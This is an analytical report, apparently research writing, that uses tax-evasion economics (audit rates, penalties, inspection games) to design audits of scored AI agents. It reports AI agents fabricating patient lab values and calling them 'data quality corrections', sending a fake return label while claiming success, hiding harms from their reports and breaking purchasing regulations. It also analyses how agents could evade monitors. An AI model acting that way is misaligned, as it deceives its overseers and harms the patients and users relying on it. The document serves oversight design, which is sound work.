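# Lessons from tax evasion research for designing audits of AI agents

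## The shared problem of taxpayers and scored AI agents

Tax evasion is illegally hiding income, or other facts that raise a tax bill, from the tax authority. Economists have studied it since the early 1970s, partly because they were puzzled that most people pay most of what they owe even though tax authorities check few returns. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS, 2024) projects that taxpayers paid about 85 percent of their 2022 taxes voluntarily and on time. The projection assumes that taxpayers still behaved as auditors found in returns from 2014 to 2016, so its steadiness over the years is partly an assumption. The missing money is concentrated in a few kinds of income. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, reports that wages are reported with 99 percent accuracy, while the misreporting rate is about 55 percent for income that employers,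 banks and other third parties report little or not at all.

AI agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks such as sending email, searching databases, placing orders and changing files. An agent often writes the only account of what it did that anyone reads, and it can score better if it leaves something out. Whatever keeps wage earners' tax returns accurate might therefore have a counterpart for agents.

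### The tax return as a self-report

On an income tax return, taxpayers report their own income and deductions, and the tax is calculated from those figures. A plumber who took cash for forty jobs knows the total, but the tax authority learns of it only if the plumber discloses it. This makes the cash a self-reported item.

In the United States, this arrangement is called voluntary compliance. On its teaching page *The Taxpayer's Responsibilities*, the IRS puts the duty to report all income on the taxpayer. The word "voluntary" has misled some people into thinking that payment is optional. According to *What Does Voluntary Tax Compliance Mean?*, the US Tax Court has called that idea "arrogant sophistry". The government means only that people do what the law requires without direct compulsion.

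An audit is a costly check of a report against the facts. IRS examiners either ask by letter for documents that support particular items or go through the taxpayer's books in an interview. Computers pick many returns for audit by comparing each one with norms for similar returns, which the IRS derives from audits of a random sample. Nothing a taxpayer enters on a return can exclude it from the random draw. A report-independent floor is a share of audits assigned regardless of the report's contents.

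Third-party reporting, also called information reporting, is a separate report of the same item by an employer, bank, customer or other party. It allows matching, in which software automatically compares a return with third-party records. According to the IRS's *Topic no. 652, Notice of underreported income*, software flags a possible discrepancy, an examiner looks at it, and the taxpayer receives a notice that proposes a corrected bill. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Notice CP 2000* tells recipients that this notice is not an audit. An audit takes up an examiner's hours, but software can compare every wage on every return, so an employee who underreports wages is likely to be discovered even with almost no chance of an audit. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) found that evasion was below 1 percent on income that third parties reported and about 37 percent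 on self-reported income.

Under withholding, the payer of income deducts the tax before the taxpayer receives the money. The IRS's *What employees need to know about income tax withholding* (2023) explains that American employers take income tax out of each paycheck and send it to the IRS in the employee's name, and that an employee who has overpaid will likely get a refund after filing. Independent contractors pay the IRS themselves. A contractor who leaves a fee off a return therefore still has the tax due on it, whereas employees have already paid tax on any wages they omit.

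Neither arrangement prevents all evasion. One remaining method is collusion, where the reporting party and the party reported on agree to give the same false account. For example, an employer and a worker can agree to put half the wage on the books and pay the rest in cash. Another is displacement, where evasion moves from a checked item to an unchecked one. A shopkeeper whose card receipts now reach the tax authority may declare them in full and inflate her expenses instead.

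### Evasion, error and avoidance

Many incorrect tax returns involve no evasion. The IRS's fraud handbook for examiners, *25.1.1 Overview/Definitions* (2021), requires both a tax owing and fraudulent intent for tax fraud, and a good-faith misunderstanding of the law rules out wilfulness. Tax avoidance also differs from evasion, because a person who avoids tax arranges their affairs in advance to owe less within the law and conceals nothing. For example, moving savings into a tax-exempt account is avoidance, misreading the rule on home offices is error, and keeping a second bank account and leaving its interest off the return is evasion.

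Real cases are often hard to classify. The Tax Policy Center's *Tax Cheats, Dodgers, Avoiders, And Evaders* places taxpayers along a continuum and says "nobody can agree" on the vocabulary. Even so, the handbook's definition of fraud is useful for AI agents because it covers "silence when good faith requires expression" as well as false statements.

### What a scored agent reports

A scored agent is an AI system that acts through tools and that people train, select or pay for according to a measured result. Scoring can happen during training. In reinforcement learning, a model's response to a task receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains that the reward has to combine correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with policy and user preference,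 and that this mixture can push a model towards conduct nobody wanted. Scoring can also happen after training, when a company gives an agent a performance indicator to meet.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2025) uses test scenarios built around such indicators. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial. The database held 30 eligible patients and 25 whose laboratory value was just above the limit. The agent overwrote the 25 records with invented values and said it had applied "data quality corrections". This is an example of a hidden harm, which is damage or a broken rule that the agent caused and either left out of its report or misdescribed.

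Dishonesty can raise an agent's score even when nobody rewards dishonesty itself. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that were both asked to return a cabinet bought online and forward the return label to a friend. The label file was unreadable. One agent told the user so. The other created a text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. This second run got the higher task score, which measured task completion and gave no credit for candour about the label.

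The problem gets worse when an agent loses points for each harm it admits. If the overseer learns of most harms from the agent's own reports, a penalty meant to discourage harm also discourages reporting it. When two runs cause the same harm and only one reports it, the silent run scores higher unless somebody checks, and training on those scores makes silence more common. This can happen even if the model has no plan to deceive. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour locally more probable.

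OpenAI's proposed remedy targets this link. After its main answer, the model writes a second report, a "confession", which is rewarded only for honesty, and nothing the model admits there lowers the main answer's score. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. They acknowledge that the model keeps any reward it gained through bad behaviour, even if it confesses.

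Audits of AI agents need a different way to separate evasion from error, since no examiner can establish what an agent intended. Zhang and colleagues judge only the observable report. Their auditor, a language model, looks for false claims, omissions of material facts and evasive wording, and it does not count a failure that the agent honestly reports. They use timing in place of wilfulness. A command's output counts as known to the agent from the step after the agent ran it, so a report can mislead only about what the agent had already seen.

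Tax avoidance also has a rough counterpart in an agent that finds a permitted but unforeseen way to raise its score and says so. Open rule-breaking falls between avoidance and evasion. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) found that purchasing agents that broke a regulation nearly always cited it in their stated reasoning. An overseer who reads that reasoning can detect the violation but still has to get the agent to comply.

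### The comparison part by part

Agarwal and colleagues start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain against the chance of getting caught and the penalty. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) bases a test of AI agents on theories of human fraud. One of its four conditions for deception, "opportunity", covers gaps in checking, such as a system that verifies only that all attachments are present. The table sets the parts side by side. "Overseer" means whoever is responsible for the agent, whether its developer or the company that uses it.

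| In taxation | For a scored agent | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer | The agent | An overseer can retrain or replace an agent |
| Tax saved by hiding income | Score kept by hiding harm | A score is not money, and the agent cannot spend it |
| Tax return | The agent's report on its work | Agents report many times a day, often in free text |
| Tax authority | The overseer | The overseer also designs the score |
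| Audit | A check of the report against logs and outside facts | The logs may already be complete |
| Fine | A penalty of some kind | See below |
| Employer or bank | A supplier, payment system or customer | Few of them have a legal duty to report |
| Withholding | Withheld credit | Waiting for confirmation delays the score |

Withheld credit means the overseer grants no score or payment until an independent record confirms the agent's claim. The row on the authority is important because a tax authority takes the taxpayer's wish for money as given, while an overseer chooses what the agent's score depends on. The overseer can therefore sometimes remove the agent's reason to hide, instead of policing the hiding.

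### Where agents differ from taxpayers

**Penalties.** A fine takes money from someone who wanted to keep it. For an AI agent, a "penalty" can be at least three different things. It can be a training update that makes the penalised behaviour less likely, as in the work of Agarwal and colleagues. It can be a sentence in the agent's instructions. Okamoto and colleagues told their purchasing agents that an audit was "unlikely" and that the fine was $2,400, exactly the price gap between the cheapest supplier with the required environmental certificate and the cheapest one without. No fine was ever collected, so the agents' behaviour shows how they respond to text about a fine. A penalty can also be withdrawal from use, which changes the withdrawn agent's conduct only if the prospect of withdrawal influences what it does beforehand. Evidence about one kind of penalty does not necessarily hold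 for the others.

An audit of one plumber reveals little about the next, but a company may run a thousand copies of one AI model, and what an auditor learns about one copy probably holds for the rest under similar instructions. This similarity also makes a gap in enforcement more harmful, because every copy may exploit it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the correlation of failures near one in a fleet that shares a base model, so the risks add up instead of averaging out as they would in a varied fleet. That figure comes from a risk model, but there is experimental support for the direction. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models with no reason to agree or disagree made choices far more alike than people's. Copies are also poor third-party checks on each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)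 warns that agents sharing a base model, training or prompts can make correlated errors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

**Records.** Tax authorities don't watch plumbers at work, but an overseer can often record everything an agent does. In *AgentDecept*, the auditor had each message, tool result and effect in order. Agents can still have self-reported items, though. If nobody reads the log, the overseer depends on the agent's report as much as if there were no log. The log also covers only what passes through the agent's tools, so it shows an order to a supplier but not what the supplier does with its waste. And some agents can tamper with the evidence. The agent in the clinical trial scenario had write access to the patient files an auditor would have consulted.

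### A running example

Suppose a purchasing agent earns 10 points for completing an order. It can earn 4 more by taking a harmful shortcut, such as buying from a cheap, fast supplier that lacks a safety certificate the company requires. If the agent discloses the shortcut, it loses the 4 points. If it hides the shortcut and the overseer discovers the harm, it loses the 4 points plus a penalty *F*. Throughout this report, "penalty" means what the agent or taxpayer loses on detection beyond the gain from hiding. For a tax evader, that includes the fine but not repayment of the evaded tax.

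| What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|
| Takes no shortcut | 10 |
| Takes the shortcut and discloses it | 10 |
| Hides the shortcut, and nobody discovers it | 14 |
| Hides the shortcut, and the overseer discovers it | 10 − *F* |

How often the last row applies depends on three quantities. The audit probability is the chance that the overseer audits a report. The detection rate is the chance that an audit finds what the agent hid. The detection probability, *p*, is the overall chance that a hidden item is discovered, whether by an audit or any other route. If audits are the only route, *p* is the product of the other two. For example, an overseer who audits one report in ten and finds the hidden item in half of those audits has a *p* of 0.05.

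The average score from hiding is then 14 − *p*(4 + *F*), while disclosure always scores 10, so hiding scores higher on average whenever *p*(4 + *F*) is less than 4. With *p* at 0.05 and *F* at 6, hiding averages 13.5 points. The company could raise *p* without more audits if the certifying body sent it a list of certified suppliers and software matched every order against that list. If this raised *p* to 0.9, hiding would average 5 points.

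*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) has a condition of the same form for AI agents that submit proposals for approval, with one more term for the effort of composing a false account compared with a true one. A lie that takes more work should need less policing. (The inequality as printed has that term with the opposite sign, but the expected gains from which it follows give this result.)

In the table, an agent that takes the shortcut and discloses it ends up with 10 points, the same as an agent that never took it. This tie separates the decision to report from the decision to cause harm. An overseer who wants to discourage the shortcut itself could take back 6 points on disclosure instead of 4, leaving the disclosing agent with 8. But an agent that had already taken the shortcut would then have more reason not to disclose it.

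## Theory of audit probability and penalty size

Economists model tax evasion as a gamble. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied Becker's theory of crime to the income tax in 1972, and Shlomo Yitzhaki changed one of their assumptions in 1974. The resulting model has the same kind of threshold as the purchasing agent example. Taken literally, it predicts far more evasion than American auditors find.

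### The decision to evade

In *An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo compares the taxpayer to an investor who splits money between a safe asset and a risky one. Declared income is the safe asset because the tax on it is certain. Hidden income is the risky asset because it escapes tax if undetected but costs the taxpayer more than the ordinary tax if detected. The taxpayer hides the amount that gives the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes to the taxpayer, weighted by their probabilities.

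In the 1972 version, the penalty depended on how much income the taxpayer hid. Yitzhaki made it proportional to the tax evaded, which is how the main American penalties work. Take one dollar of evaded tax. With probability 1 − *p* nobody discovers it, and the taxpayer keeps the dollar. With probability *p* the taxpayer hands the dollar back and also pays a fine of *f* dollars. The expected return is therefore

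(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × *f* = 1 − *p*(1 + *f*).

Evasion is profitable on average when this number is positive, or equivalently when *f* is below (1 − *p*)/*p*. If *p* is 1 percent, a fine of at least 99 times the tax is needed to deter a risk-neutral taxpayer, who cares only about the average outcome.

Risk aversion limits how much tax people evade, but even a cautious taxpayer will evade some when the expected return is positive, because a very small gamble carries little risk. Suppose someone earns $100,000, owes 30 percent tax, and faces a *p* of 10 percent and a fine of three times the evaded tax. Each evaded dollar returns 60 cents on average. If a 1 percent loss of income hurts this person equally at every income level (economists call this logarithmic utility), the best choice is to evade $14,000 of the $30,000 due.

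If the tax rate rises to 40 percent, the same person evades $12,000, and the hidden income falls from about $47,000 to $30,000. This is Yitzhaki's best-known result. The gain and the fine rise together, so the odds on each dollar of evaded tax stay the same, but the taxpayer is poorer and takes less risk. In the 1972 version, a higher tax rate could either increase or reduce evasion. Balassone and Jones (1998) describe how critics found Yitzhaki's answer counterintuitive and looked for assumptions that would reverse it. Their dispute is about tax rates and does not affect the threshold for *p* and *f*.

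### US audit rates and the compliance puzzle

According to the IRS's Data Book for 2025, the agency has examined 0.36 percent of the individual returns filed for tax years 2015 to 2023. It may still audit more of the newer returns, but the rate for 2021, the latest year for which the time limit on audits has passed, was also about 0.3 percent. For people who reported $10 million or more, the 2021 rate was 6.6 percent. If the chance of being caught equaled the audit rate, deterring evasion would require a fine of about 277 times the tax for the average taxpayer and about 14 times for the richest group.

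Actual fines are far smaller than this. *Tax Compliance* (Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein, 1998) gives the usual American civil penalty as 20 percent of the underpaid tax, rising to 75 percent for fraud. In 1995, the IRS penalized only 4.1 percent of the taxpayers whose returns it reassessed after an audit. Even with a 75 percent fine, if *p* is 0.36 percent, each dollar of evaded tax gains the evader more than 99 cents on average, so the theory predicts that nearly everyone will hide as much as they can.

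Taxpayers evade much less than the model predicts. When the IRS audited a random sample of 1988 returns, it found that 53 percent of households had paid the right amount, 40 percent too little and 7 percent too much. Andreoni and his co-authors assume that the overpayers made honest mistakes and that about as many people underpaid by mistake. On that assumption, roughly two thirds of taxpayers meant to pay what they owed. The audits missed some hidden income, so the true share may be lower, but it would have to be far lower to match the model. Economists have offered two main explanations for this compliance puzzle.

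### Tax morale

The first answer is that most people are unwilling to cheat whatever the odds, which economists call tax morale. Sandmo adds it to the model as guilt that the taxpayer feels about hiding income even if nobody finds out. A taxpayer then evades only if the expected gain from hiding a dollar exceeds the guilt it causes. This can explain why many people never evade. In Sandmo's version, those who do evade still hide less when *p* or the fine goes up.

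Morale alone does not easily explain the pattern of evasion. Slemrod's 2007 survey, *Cheating Ourselves*, found a clear correlation, line by line on the tax return, between compliance and enforcement mechanisms such as information reports and withholding. If honesty were mainly a personal trait, the same person should be about equally honest on every line. Slemrod also cites American use taxes, which residents owe to their own state on goods bought from sellers elsewhere. States could hardly enforce these taxes, and people failed to pay about 90 percent of what they owed. Many of those who ignored the use tax must have declared their wages almost perfectly.

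*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010), the full paper on the Danish audit experiment, compares the two explanations, morale and opportunity, more directly. It uses age, sex, marital status, church membership and place of residence as rough stand-ins for social and cultural influences. Some of these were correlated with evasion, but they mattered very little next to whether a person had self-reported income and how much. Because the stand-ins are crude measures of conscience, the result is weaker evidence against morale than for the importance of opportunity.

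I would be wrong to drop morale entirely, though, on the American numbers.

In 1992, third parties reported about three quarters of the income that taxpayers should have declared, yet the IRS estimated that taxpayers declared 91.7 percent of it. Even if taxpayers declared all the income that third parties reported, they must also have declared about two thirds of the rest. Audits of around 1 percent of returns cannot explain why they declared so much. Possible explanations include conscience and an exaggerated fear of audits, since taxpayers act on the probability of detection they imagine.

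### Detection that differs by item

The second answer is to keep the model and correct *p*. Because of matching, *p* is close to 1 for wages even when the audit rate is below 1 percent. At a *p* of 0.9, a fine of 11 percent of the tax is enough to make evasion unprofitable on average. The ordinary 20 percent penalty is enough for any item with a *p* above 0.83.

The IRS received 4.5 billion information returns in fiscal year 2025. It closed 987,460 cases that began with a mismatch between those records and a tax return, about twice its 497,621 audits. This comparison understates the effect of matching, because people who expect the IRS to check their return against its records have little reason to create a discrepancy.

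Kleven and his co-authors also let *p* rise with the amount hidden, since a larger gap is more likely to look suspicious. Hiding one more dollar then raises the chance of being caught for all the dollars already hidden. Suppose a plumber faces a 75 percent fine and can evade $10,000 of tax with a *p* of 10 percent. The expected gain is $8,250. If evading $12,000 would raise *p* to 30 percent, the expected gain drops to $5,700, so the plumber is better off stopping at $10,000. This could explain some of the honest reporting of income that no third party sees. *Tax Compliance and Perceptions of the Risks of Detection and Criminal Prosecution* applies the same assumption to each line of the return. It adds that evidence about self-employment income is often circumstantial, which makes such income harder for auditors to establish.

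The item-specific answer explains the puzzle well for wages but only partly for cash income. It also complicates enforcement, because an evader can choose which item to falsify. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) analyses this choice for people scored by an algorithm. In its example, a loan applicant falls one point short of acceptance. The applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, fake an income figure at 0.3, or fake a statement of assets at 0.2. Getting caught leaves the applicant 2 units worse off than acceptance, so the expected cost of a fake is its initial cost plus twice its detection probability.

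| Detection probability | Price of faking income | Price of faking assets | Price of the credential | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for both | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Fake assets |
| 5% for income, 15% for assets | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Fake income |
| 40% for both | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Earn the credential |

The top and bottom rows come from Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, and the middle row follows from their formula. Tripling the checks on assets alone leads the applicant to falsify income instead of assets. To make the credential the cheapest route, the lender needs to detect false income with a probability of at least 15 percent and false assets with a probability of at least 20 percent.

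An AI purchasing agent could respond in the same way. If its overseer starts to check safety certificates but not delivery dates, the agent may then gain more from falsifying delivery dates than from falsifying certificates.

### The threshold for the purchasing agent

In the running example, hiding the shortcut pays when *p*(4 + *F*) is less than 4, or equivalently when

(1 − *p*) × 4 > *p* × *F*.

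Suppose the overseer audits 5 percent of reports and an audit finds the hidden shortcut 60 percent of the time. Then *p* is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, and *F* must exceed about 129 points, which is about 32 times the gain from the shortcut and almost 13 times the score for a clean order. A detection rate below 100 percent is realistic. Even for the IRS's intensive random audits, Feinstein (1991), in *An econometric analysis of income tax evasion and its detection*, had to estimate separately how much people evaded and what fraction of it the examiners found.

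| What the overseer does | *p* | Penalty needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Audits 5% of reports and finds 60% of hidden shortcuts | 0.03 | 129 |
| Audits 5% and finds all of them | 0.05 | 76 |
| Audits 20% and finds 60% | 0.12 | 29 |
| Audits every report and finds 60% | 0.60 | 2.7 |
| Matches every order against the certifier's list | 0.90 | 0.4 |

With the 6-point penalty from the earlier example, *p* would have to reach 0.4. At a detection rate of 60 percent, the overseer would have to audit two thirds of all reports.

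The meaning of *p* also depends on how the penalty reaches the agent. In reinforcement learning, *p* is how often hidden shortcuts were penalized during training. For an agent that only reads about audits in its instructions, *p* is the rate the text leads it to expect, which may be far from the real one.

### Why very large penalties disappoint

Audits take time, but setting a higher penalty takes almost no effort, so the formula seems to favor very few audits and enormous penalties. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, by Saunders, made an early proposal of this kind for AI. In its example, an AI has to write an original essay using a library too large for its overseer to read. The overseer compares the essay with a small random selection of the books. This check rarely catches copying, so when it does, the AI receives a negative reward inversely proportional to the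 chance of discovery. Any action that the AI knows is forbidden then has a negative expected reward, however small that chance is.

Trading less detection for more punishment still requires some chance of detection, since no penalty deters an act that nobody can discover, and a good estimate of that chance. The trade also had little support from tax data when Slemrod wrote. He found no compelling evidence on how the size of the penalty, as distinct from the probability of punishment, affects evasion. There are also several reasons to expect large penalties to deter less than the formula implies.

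One problem is concealment. The economist Arun Malik argued in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) that offenders put more effort into avoiding detection when fines are larger. Suppose the purchasing agent could cut *p* from 0.03 to 0.01 by wording its reports differently. The change is worth 0.2 points per order with a 6-point penalty and about 2.7 points with a 129-point penalty. Even with the larger penalty, hiding is worthwhile again once *p* falls to 0.01. This problem applies fully to trained models, because training reinforces whichever reports escape the penalty. Researchers have begun to study this risk in training experiments. Saunders also noticed that an AI unsure whether an action is forbidden would lean towards actions whose violations are hardest to detect.

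Offenders may also be unable to pay. Andreoni and his co-authors cite bankruptcy as a standard reason why economists cap fines. An AI agent cannot go bankrupt, and an overseer can subtract 129 points as easily as 6. But developers often clip or rescale rewards to keep training stable, which can limit the effective penalty. If the largest loss that still affects training is 20 points beyond the forfeited gain, *p* must be at least 17 percent. Rare penalties also make training less reliable. With *p* at 0.03, there is a 22 percent chance that audits catch none of 50 runs with hidden shortcuts, and training on those runs would only reinforce hiding.

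Enforcers also respond to incentives and scruples, and they may hesitate to impose a punishment they consider excessive. If so, a larger fine lowers the chance that anyone pays it. Sandmo points out that discovery doesn't always lead to conviction, because a court may reject the tax authority's assessment. Slemrod quotes a former IRS commissioner who testified that the agency had a reputation for "trading [penalties] away" in corporate cases. This objection to large penalties is weak in training, where software deducts points automatically. It is stronger when the penalty is withdrawal from use and a manager has to decide whether to give up a useful agent over one missing certificate.

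If every offence carries the maximum penalty, the penalty also gives neither a person nor a trained model a reason to choose a small offence over a large one. Suppose the overseer deducts a little over 129 points for any hidden shortcut, and a more dangerous shortcut gains 8 points instead of 4. At a *p* of 0.03, the penalty deters the 4-point shortcut, but hiding the 8-point one still yields almost 4 points on average. Yitzhaki's fine avoids this problem because it grows with the tax evaded, and an overseer could also scale the penalty to the gain or the harm. That only works if the penalty for small offences is well below the maximum.

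Finally, large penalties also punish honest mistakes. Mistakes are common enough that 7 percent of American households overpaid their taxes in 1988. Suppose the purchasing agent has a one in five chance of overlooking a missing certificate on a complicated order, and the auditor cannot tell oversight from concealment. A 129-point penalty then lowers the agent's score by an average of about 0.8 points for each such order it accepts, and training would push it towards simpler orders. Saunders describes the same effect with an AI that would rather analyse an obscure blog post than Shakespeare, because it might accidentally repeat one of the many books about Shakespeare.

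Ebrahimi and Franceschetti model how false accusations affect the best balance between detection and punishment. Applicants in the model respond only to the detection probability multiplied by what they lose when caught, so many combinations of the two deter equally well. A lender that ignores the harm to wrongly accused applicants chooses the harshest penalty allowed and the least detection, while a planner who counts that harm chooses a milder penalty and more detection. When the harm grows with the square of the penalty, the planner's best penalty does not depend on how much an applicant gains by cheating. If cheating becomes more tempting, the planner increases detection and keeps the penalty the same.

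## Theory of choosing whom to audit

The deterrence condition treats the audit probability as fixed. In practice, a tax authority chooses which returns to audit, usually after reading them, and can abandon its plan if audits no longer bring in more than they cost. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, objected that earlier models had left out the tax authority as a decision-maker. They argued that tax evasion differs from most crime because taxpayers must file a report, which the IRS uses to decide whom to audit. Their model treats the IRS as a player that tries to maximize revenue minus audit costs.

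### The inspection game

If every taxpayer is honest, an audit costs money and recovers nothing, so the IRS has no reason to carry it out. But if the IRS audits nobody, taxpayers gain by hiding income. Economists call this an inspection game. In the usual equilibrium, some taxpayers cheat and the IRS audits some returns.

A simplified version has 1,000 taxpayers: 700 with low incomes who owe $10,000 each, and 300 with high incomes who owe $20,000 each. An audit costs $4,000 and always reveals the true income. A high earner who reports a low income saves $10,000, but if audited must pay that $10,000 plus a $10,000 fine. The IRS never audits anyone who reports a high income, because the audit would not find any more tax owed.

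An audit of a false claim brings in $20,000, so auditing low-income claims breaks even when one in five is false. A risk-neutral high earner breaks even by lying when the IRS audits half of those claims. Both conditions hold when 175 high earners lie, making 175 of the 875 low-income claims false, and the IRS audits half of the 875. If fewer people lied, audits would lose money and the IRS would cut back, which would tempt people to lie again.

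Graetz and colleagues also include "habitual compliers", who report correctly whatever the odds of an audit. Of the 300 high earners, 175 lie whether 50 or 100 are habitual compliers. Wilde explains this result in Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a plain-language account of the research, and concludes that advertisements urging people to be good citizens may be irrelevant. The number of liars does change if only 150 high earners are strategic. Fewer than one claim in five could then be false, so the IRS would stop auditing and all 150 would lie. The model also assumes that the IRS can carry out every audit that pays for itself, whereas Congress sets the real budget.

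In this example, doubling the fine to $20,000 reduces the number of liars from 175 to about 108, and the IRS audits a third of low-income claims instead of half. Evasion falls because the IRS collects the fine, so each successful audit is worth more to it.

### Committing to a rule in advance

The 1986 model rules out announced audit plans as "empty threats" because taxpayers know that, once they have filed their returns, the IRS would do better by dropping some of the audits.

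A tax authority that could commit to an audit rate in advance would collect more. Suppose the IRS in the example credibly promises to audit slightly more than half of all low-income claims. Lying no longer pays, so all 300 high earners tell the truth. The IRS then audits about 350 returns instead of about 438, and its revenue after audit costs rises from $11.25 million to $11.6 million. But those 350 audits cost $1.4 million and find no false claims, so once returns are filed, the IRS could save that money by cancelling them.

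Economists have worked out which audit rule such an authority should promise to follow. Townsend (1979) studied the general problem of contracts in which one party must pay to verify what the other reports. *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1985) applied the idea to taxes, comparing random audits with a cutoff rule, under which the IRS audits every reported income below a set level and none above it. The cutoff rule does at least as well as random audits and can do better. Taxpayers with incomes below the cutoff report truthfully because they are certain to be audited, and those with higher incomes never report less than the cutoff. Every audit therefore falls on someone who had no reason to lie, so the IRS is especially tempted to break its promise.

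In work published in 1987, Kim Border and Joel Sobel looked for the best audit rule. In their solution, as Caltech describes it, the audit probability falls as reported income rises, audited taxpayers who lied pay a fine, and those who were honest receive a rebate. Border doubted that rebates would ever become law. It might be unfair to reward some honest people at random and not others, and legislators would be unlikely to pay citizens for doing their duty.

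Those objections are weak when the bonus goes to an AI agent. In the purchasing example, a bonus for each report that passes an audit deters as much as an equal increase in the penalty *F*, because an agent caught hiding the shortcut loses the bonus and incurs the penalty. With the penalty capped at 20 points, the detection probability had to be at least 17 percent. Adding a 20-point bonus would lower that minimum to about 9 percent.

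Commitment is also easier for an overseer during training, since software can send a fixed share of runs to an auditor whatever earlier audits found. After release, a company that has paid for 500 audits without finding a problem will be tempted to skip the next 500. Tax economists have suggested handing audits to a separate manager whose incentive pay depends on aggregate audit performance, and a company could do the same. According to Caltech's account, the existing tax programme closest to commitment is matching tax returns against third-party reports, because everyone knows that the check will happen. Wilde advised the government to "change the nature of the game" by extending third-party reporting.

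### A solver and an auditor that both learn

Agarwal and colleagues apply the inspection game to two AI models. A "solver" answers a question, and an "auditor" decides whether to send the answer for a thorough check. Training adjusts both models, so the auditor's incentive to audit can disappear, as the IRS's can.

The solver receives r_A if nobody checks its answer or the answer passes, and r_M if a check exposes misconduct. Misconduct also brings it an extra gain, Ω. In the purchasing example, Ω is the 4 points from the shortcut, and r_A − r_M is those 4 points plus the penalty *F*. The auditor earns r_catch for exposing misconduct, pays r_audit for every audit, and pays a further r_fp when the audited answer was sound. The two sides balance when

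share of honest answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

audit probability = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

The solver's penalty appears only in the second formula. If the auditor earns 9 points for a catch and loses 1 point for each audit and 1 more for a false alarm, the honest share is 8/10. At that share, the auditor gains an average of 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 − 1 = 0 points per audit, so it has no reason to audit more or less.

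| Rewards | Audit probability | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty *F* of 6 points | 40% | 80% |
| Penalty *F* of 36 points | 10% | 80% |
| Penalty *F* of 6, and 19 points for a catch | 40% | 90% |
| Penalty *F* of 6, and audits cost 0.5 points | 40% | 85% |

The sixfold penalty ends up reducing audits without making the solver more honest. It would make the solver more honest if auditing stayed at 40 percent, but the auditor would then have too little to catch and would audit less until hiding became worthwhile again. The IRS example had a different result because the IRS keeps the fines. An overseer could copy that by tying the auditor's reward to the solver's penalty, though this would also give the auditor more reason to raise doubtful alarms.

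Errors in the checking process raise the required audit rate. Suppose the thorough check rejects 70 percent of bad answers but also 10 percent of good ones. The solver's incentive to behave depends only on the difference, 60 percentage points, so the required audit rate in the first row rises from 40 percent to 67 percent.

Training may never reach these values. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the balance is not stable, because the two models do not generally move towards it as they adjust to each other. The researchers therefore propose changing the rewards throughout training to keep the solver near full honesty while the auditor rarely has to act.

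### The coding experiment

The test used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as both solver and auditor. The solver either wrote a program for a problem or abstained. The auditor saw the program and either wrote one test that it predicted the program would fail, or abstained. Over 80 rounds, a controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had led to better results on problems outside the training set. It scored a correct answer at 1, a caught error at 0.5, an abstention at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and an uncaught error at −1.

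The solver's "hallucination rate", the share of its responses that were wrong programs, fell from 0.619 to 0.286. It ended at 0.608 and 0.598 under two fixed sets of rewards, and at 0.622 when the solver trained without an auditor.

A solver can lower this rate by abstaining, and this one abstained much more often. But it mostly declined problems it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer everything, it failed 86 percent of the problems it would have declined, compared with 58 percent of all problems. On a separate benchmark of programming-contest problems, its hallucination rate was 0.57, compared with 0.84 under the simpler of the fixed rewards, but it solved fewer problems overall. The researchers ran each method once, with one random seed and one 7-billion-parameter model. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but how much it depends on the model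 and task is unknown.

One of the runs with fixed rewards resembles the inspection game. Partway through training, the auditor was abstaining 99.7 percent of the time, and uncaught errors dominated. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the solver had improved and the rewards gave the auditor too little incentive to keep looking. This seems incomplete to me, since the solver still submitted wrong programs in about 60 percent of its responses to held-out problems. An auditor that is bad at writing failing tests might also learn to abstain.

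### When admissions attract audits

In the tax models, the authority concentrates its audits on people who report little income, so a taxpayer can escape an audit only by reporting more and paying more tax. An overseer of AI agents can easily create the opposite incentive by auditing orders where the agent mentioned a problem. An agent that says nothing then keeps its points and avoids the audit.

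*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind *AgentDecept*) works through an example of this. A language model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each factor in the input influenced its answer. In a hiring question, for example, it might rate the candidates' race and gender, their punctuality and their qualifications. A verifier can test a rating by changing that factor several times and counting how often the answer changes. Each test costs money, so the verifier tests only some factors, and the obvious choice is to test the ones the model rates as important.

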